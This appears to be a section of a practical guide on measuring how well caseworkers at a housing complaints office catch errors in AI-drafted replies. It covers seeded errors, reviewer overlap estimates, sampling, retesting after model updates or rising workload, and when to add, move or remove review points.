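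### Four measures that can mislead

A very short **time per case** can show that a caseworker can't have read the letter, but a long one doesn't show that she read it carefully, since she may have been on the phone. An average can also hide rushed reviews, because a three-minute average could mean half the letters took 20 seconds and half took nearly six minutes. Faster reviews aren't necessarily more accurate either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

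**Agreement between independent reviewers** is usually high for reasons unrelated to how well they catch errors. Suppose two caseworkers check the same 1,000 drafts, 40 of which contain errors. If both approve everything, they agree 100% of the time but catch no errors. If each catches 70% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, they disagree on about 17 drafts, which lowers their agreement to 98.3%.

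The overlap between the errors the two caseworkers find is more informative. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from how many animals they catch twice. If each caseworker finds 28 errors and 20 of them are the same, the estimated total is 28 × 28 ÷ 20, or about 39. Together they found 36, so by this estimate both missed about three. The estimate is probably too low, because the two are likely to miss some of the same errors, especially if both have read the summary.

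**The number of errors found after a reply is sent** depends on who is looking. The PCAOB's standard cautions auditors not to infer that a check works because they found no errors in the accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record whether people found each defect during review, after review or once the work was in use. This record is useful, but the share of known errors caught in review can overstate how well review works. If caseworkers catch 28 of 40 errors and tenants or colleagues later notice only 3 of the other 12, the review appears to have caught 28 of 31, or 90%, when it caught 70%.

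The office can correct for this by having someone carefully check a random sample of approved replies. If 4% of drafts are faulty before review and 1.2% of replies are faulty afterwards, the review removed 70% of the errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a similar comparison in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The complaints office would need a large sample, because 300 approved replies would contain only three or four faulty ones.

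Complaints come late and reveal only some of the errors. Their number can also mislead, because it can rise after an improvement, such as printing a phone number at the end of each reply, or fall because of a fault, such as a filter that removes tenants' second letters.

### Testing the notice

A caseworker may remember every word of the notice and still not know which letters are risky. The office can test this before and after she reads the notice by showing her 20 old letters without their drafts. Ten of the letters led to a material error. She marks the ones she expects to cause trouble and writes down what she would check. If she marks six of the risky letters and six of the others in the first test, she is guessing. If she marks eight and three in the second, she has probably learned something. The office needs both numbers because she could find every risky letter by marking all 20.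 The second test should use new letters so that she can't rely on memory.

A caseworker may predict correctly and still not check differently at her desk. The office should therefore compare what caseworkers do before and after they get the notice, such as how often they open the scan of a handwritten letter, and how many seeded errors they catch. It could give the notice to six caseworkers first and to the other six two weeks later. If both groups improve at the same time, something other than the notice, such as a quiet fortnight, is probably responsible. Caseworkers' own views on whether the notice helped are weaker evidence, since people can feel more confident without becoming more accurate.

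Small tests are often inconclusive. If caseworkers catch 35 of 50 seeds before the notice and 42 of 50 after it, the improvement is 14 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 2-point decline to a 30-point gain. With 200 seeds in each test and the same catch rates, the range would narrow to a gain of 6 to 22 points. The office will get a clearer answer from the same number of seeds if it plants only the errors the notice describes.

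### When to test again

A test result describes one version of the AI, one mix of letters and one workload. The association should record all three beside the catch rate on its map. Much the same events that call for a new map also make the test result out of date, but each calls for a different first step:

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, setting or provider | The kinds of error and how common they are | Check a fresh random sample of drafts, then plant the new kinds of error |
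| A new kind of case, such as complaints by voice message | Caseworkers don't know how the AI fails on it | Sample the new cases separately and repeat the prediction test |
| Rising volume | Time and attention per letter | Compare time per letter with reading time, then plant errors at busy hours |
| An incident | Perhaps nothing, or the check may have a gap | Take the faulty draft through the check, step by step |

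A new version of the AI can make both the notice and the measured catch rate wrong. If a fresh sample of 300 drafts contains 24 errors, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 12%, so a notice that gives the rate as 1 draft in 25 is no longer accurate and should be changed to about 1 in 12.

When volume rises, reviewers can start approving work without properly checking it, even if no one decided to lower the standard. This seems to have happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied. The Swiss aviation security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer projected threats after ten minutes. A test run when reviewers have a light workload would therefore overstate the share of errors they catch when they are busy.

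An incident is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the review has got worse. If caseworkers check every draft and catch 70% of the faulty ones, 12 faulty replies still go out on an ordinary day. The office should check whether it has been testing for that kind of error. If it hasn't, it should add that kind to its seeded errors and consider including it in the notice.

US federal agencies have to prepare for such changes. According to MeriTalk, the 2025 revision of the government's internal control standards calls for a documented process for assessing significant changes, so that agencies can adapt their controls quickly. The association should also test at least once a year, even without a trigger. Under *AS 2201*, auditors should vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable, and the office could do the same by changing the weeks and kinds of error it tests.

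### Adding, moving or removing a review point

The office should add a review point when a sample shows serious errors at a step that nobody checks. If staff read the 500 letters that the filter removed over two weeks and find ten real complaints, they have good reason to add a daily check.

A team should move a review step when reviewers find the errors too late or can't see the evidence. For example, caseworkers might correct nearly every wrong urgency label, but only when the letter reaches the front of the queue, two days after the repair deadline. More training wouldn't help, because the check has to happen before the letter enters the queue.

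Removing a review point can be right for two reasons. The first is that the review doesn't work. If caseworkers catch only 17 of 50 seeds, the confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 22% to 48%, well below the 62.5% needed to cover the review's cost. Fifty seeds are enough to show that this check falls short, although they weren't enough to show that the one that caught 35 works well enough. Under the PCAOB's standard, it likewise takes less evidence to conclude that a check is ineffective than to conclude that it is effective. The office should first try a better screen or more time, then test again. If the result is no better, it should spend the hours elsewhere and find another safeguard, or stop using AI for those letters.

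The other reason is that the AI has improved. Suppose that after an update a careful sample of 600 routine drafts contains nine errors. The true rate is then probably between 0.8% and 2.8%. Even if caseworkers catch 81% of errors, the top of the range from the seeded test, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 3.1%. The true rate is probably lower, so the office can stop checking routine drafts, apart from those that the law or its own fixed rules require a person to check. It should keep sampling the unchecked drafts, because the next update could undo the improvement. It also has to change the notice to tenants on the day the checks stop.
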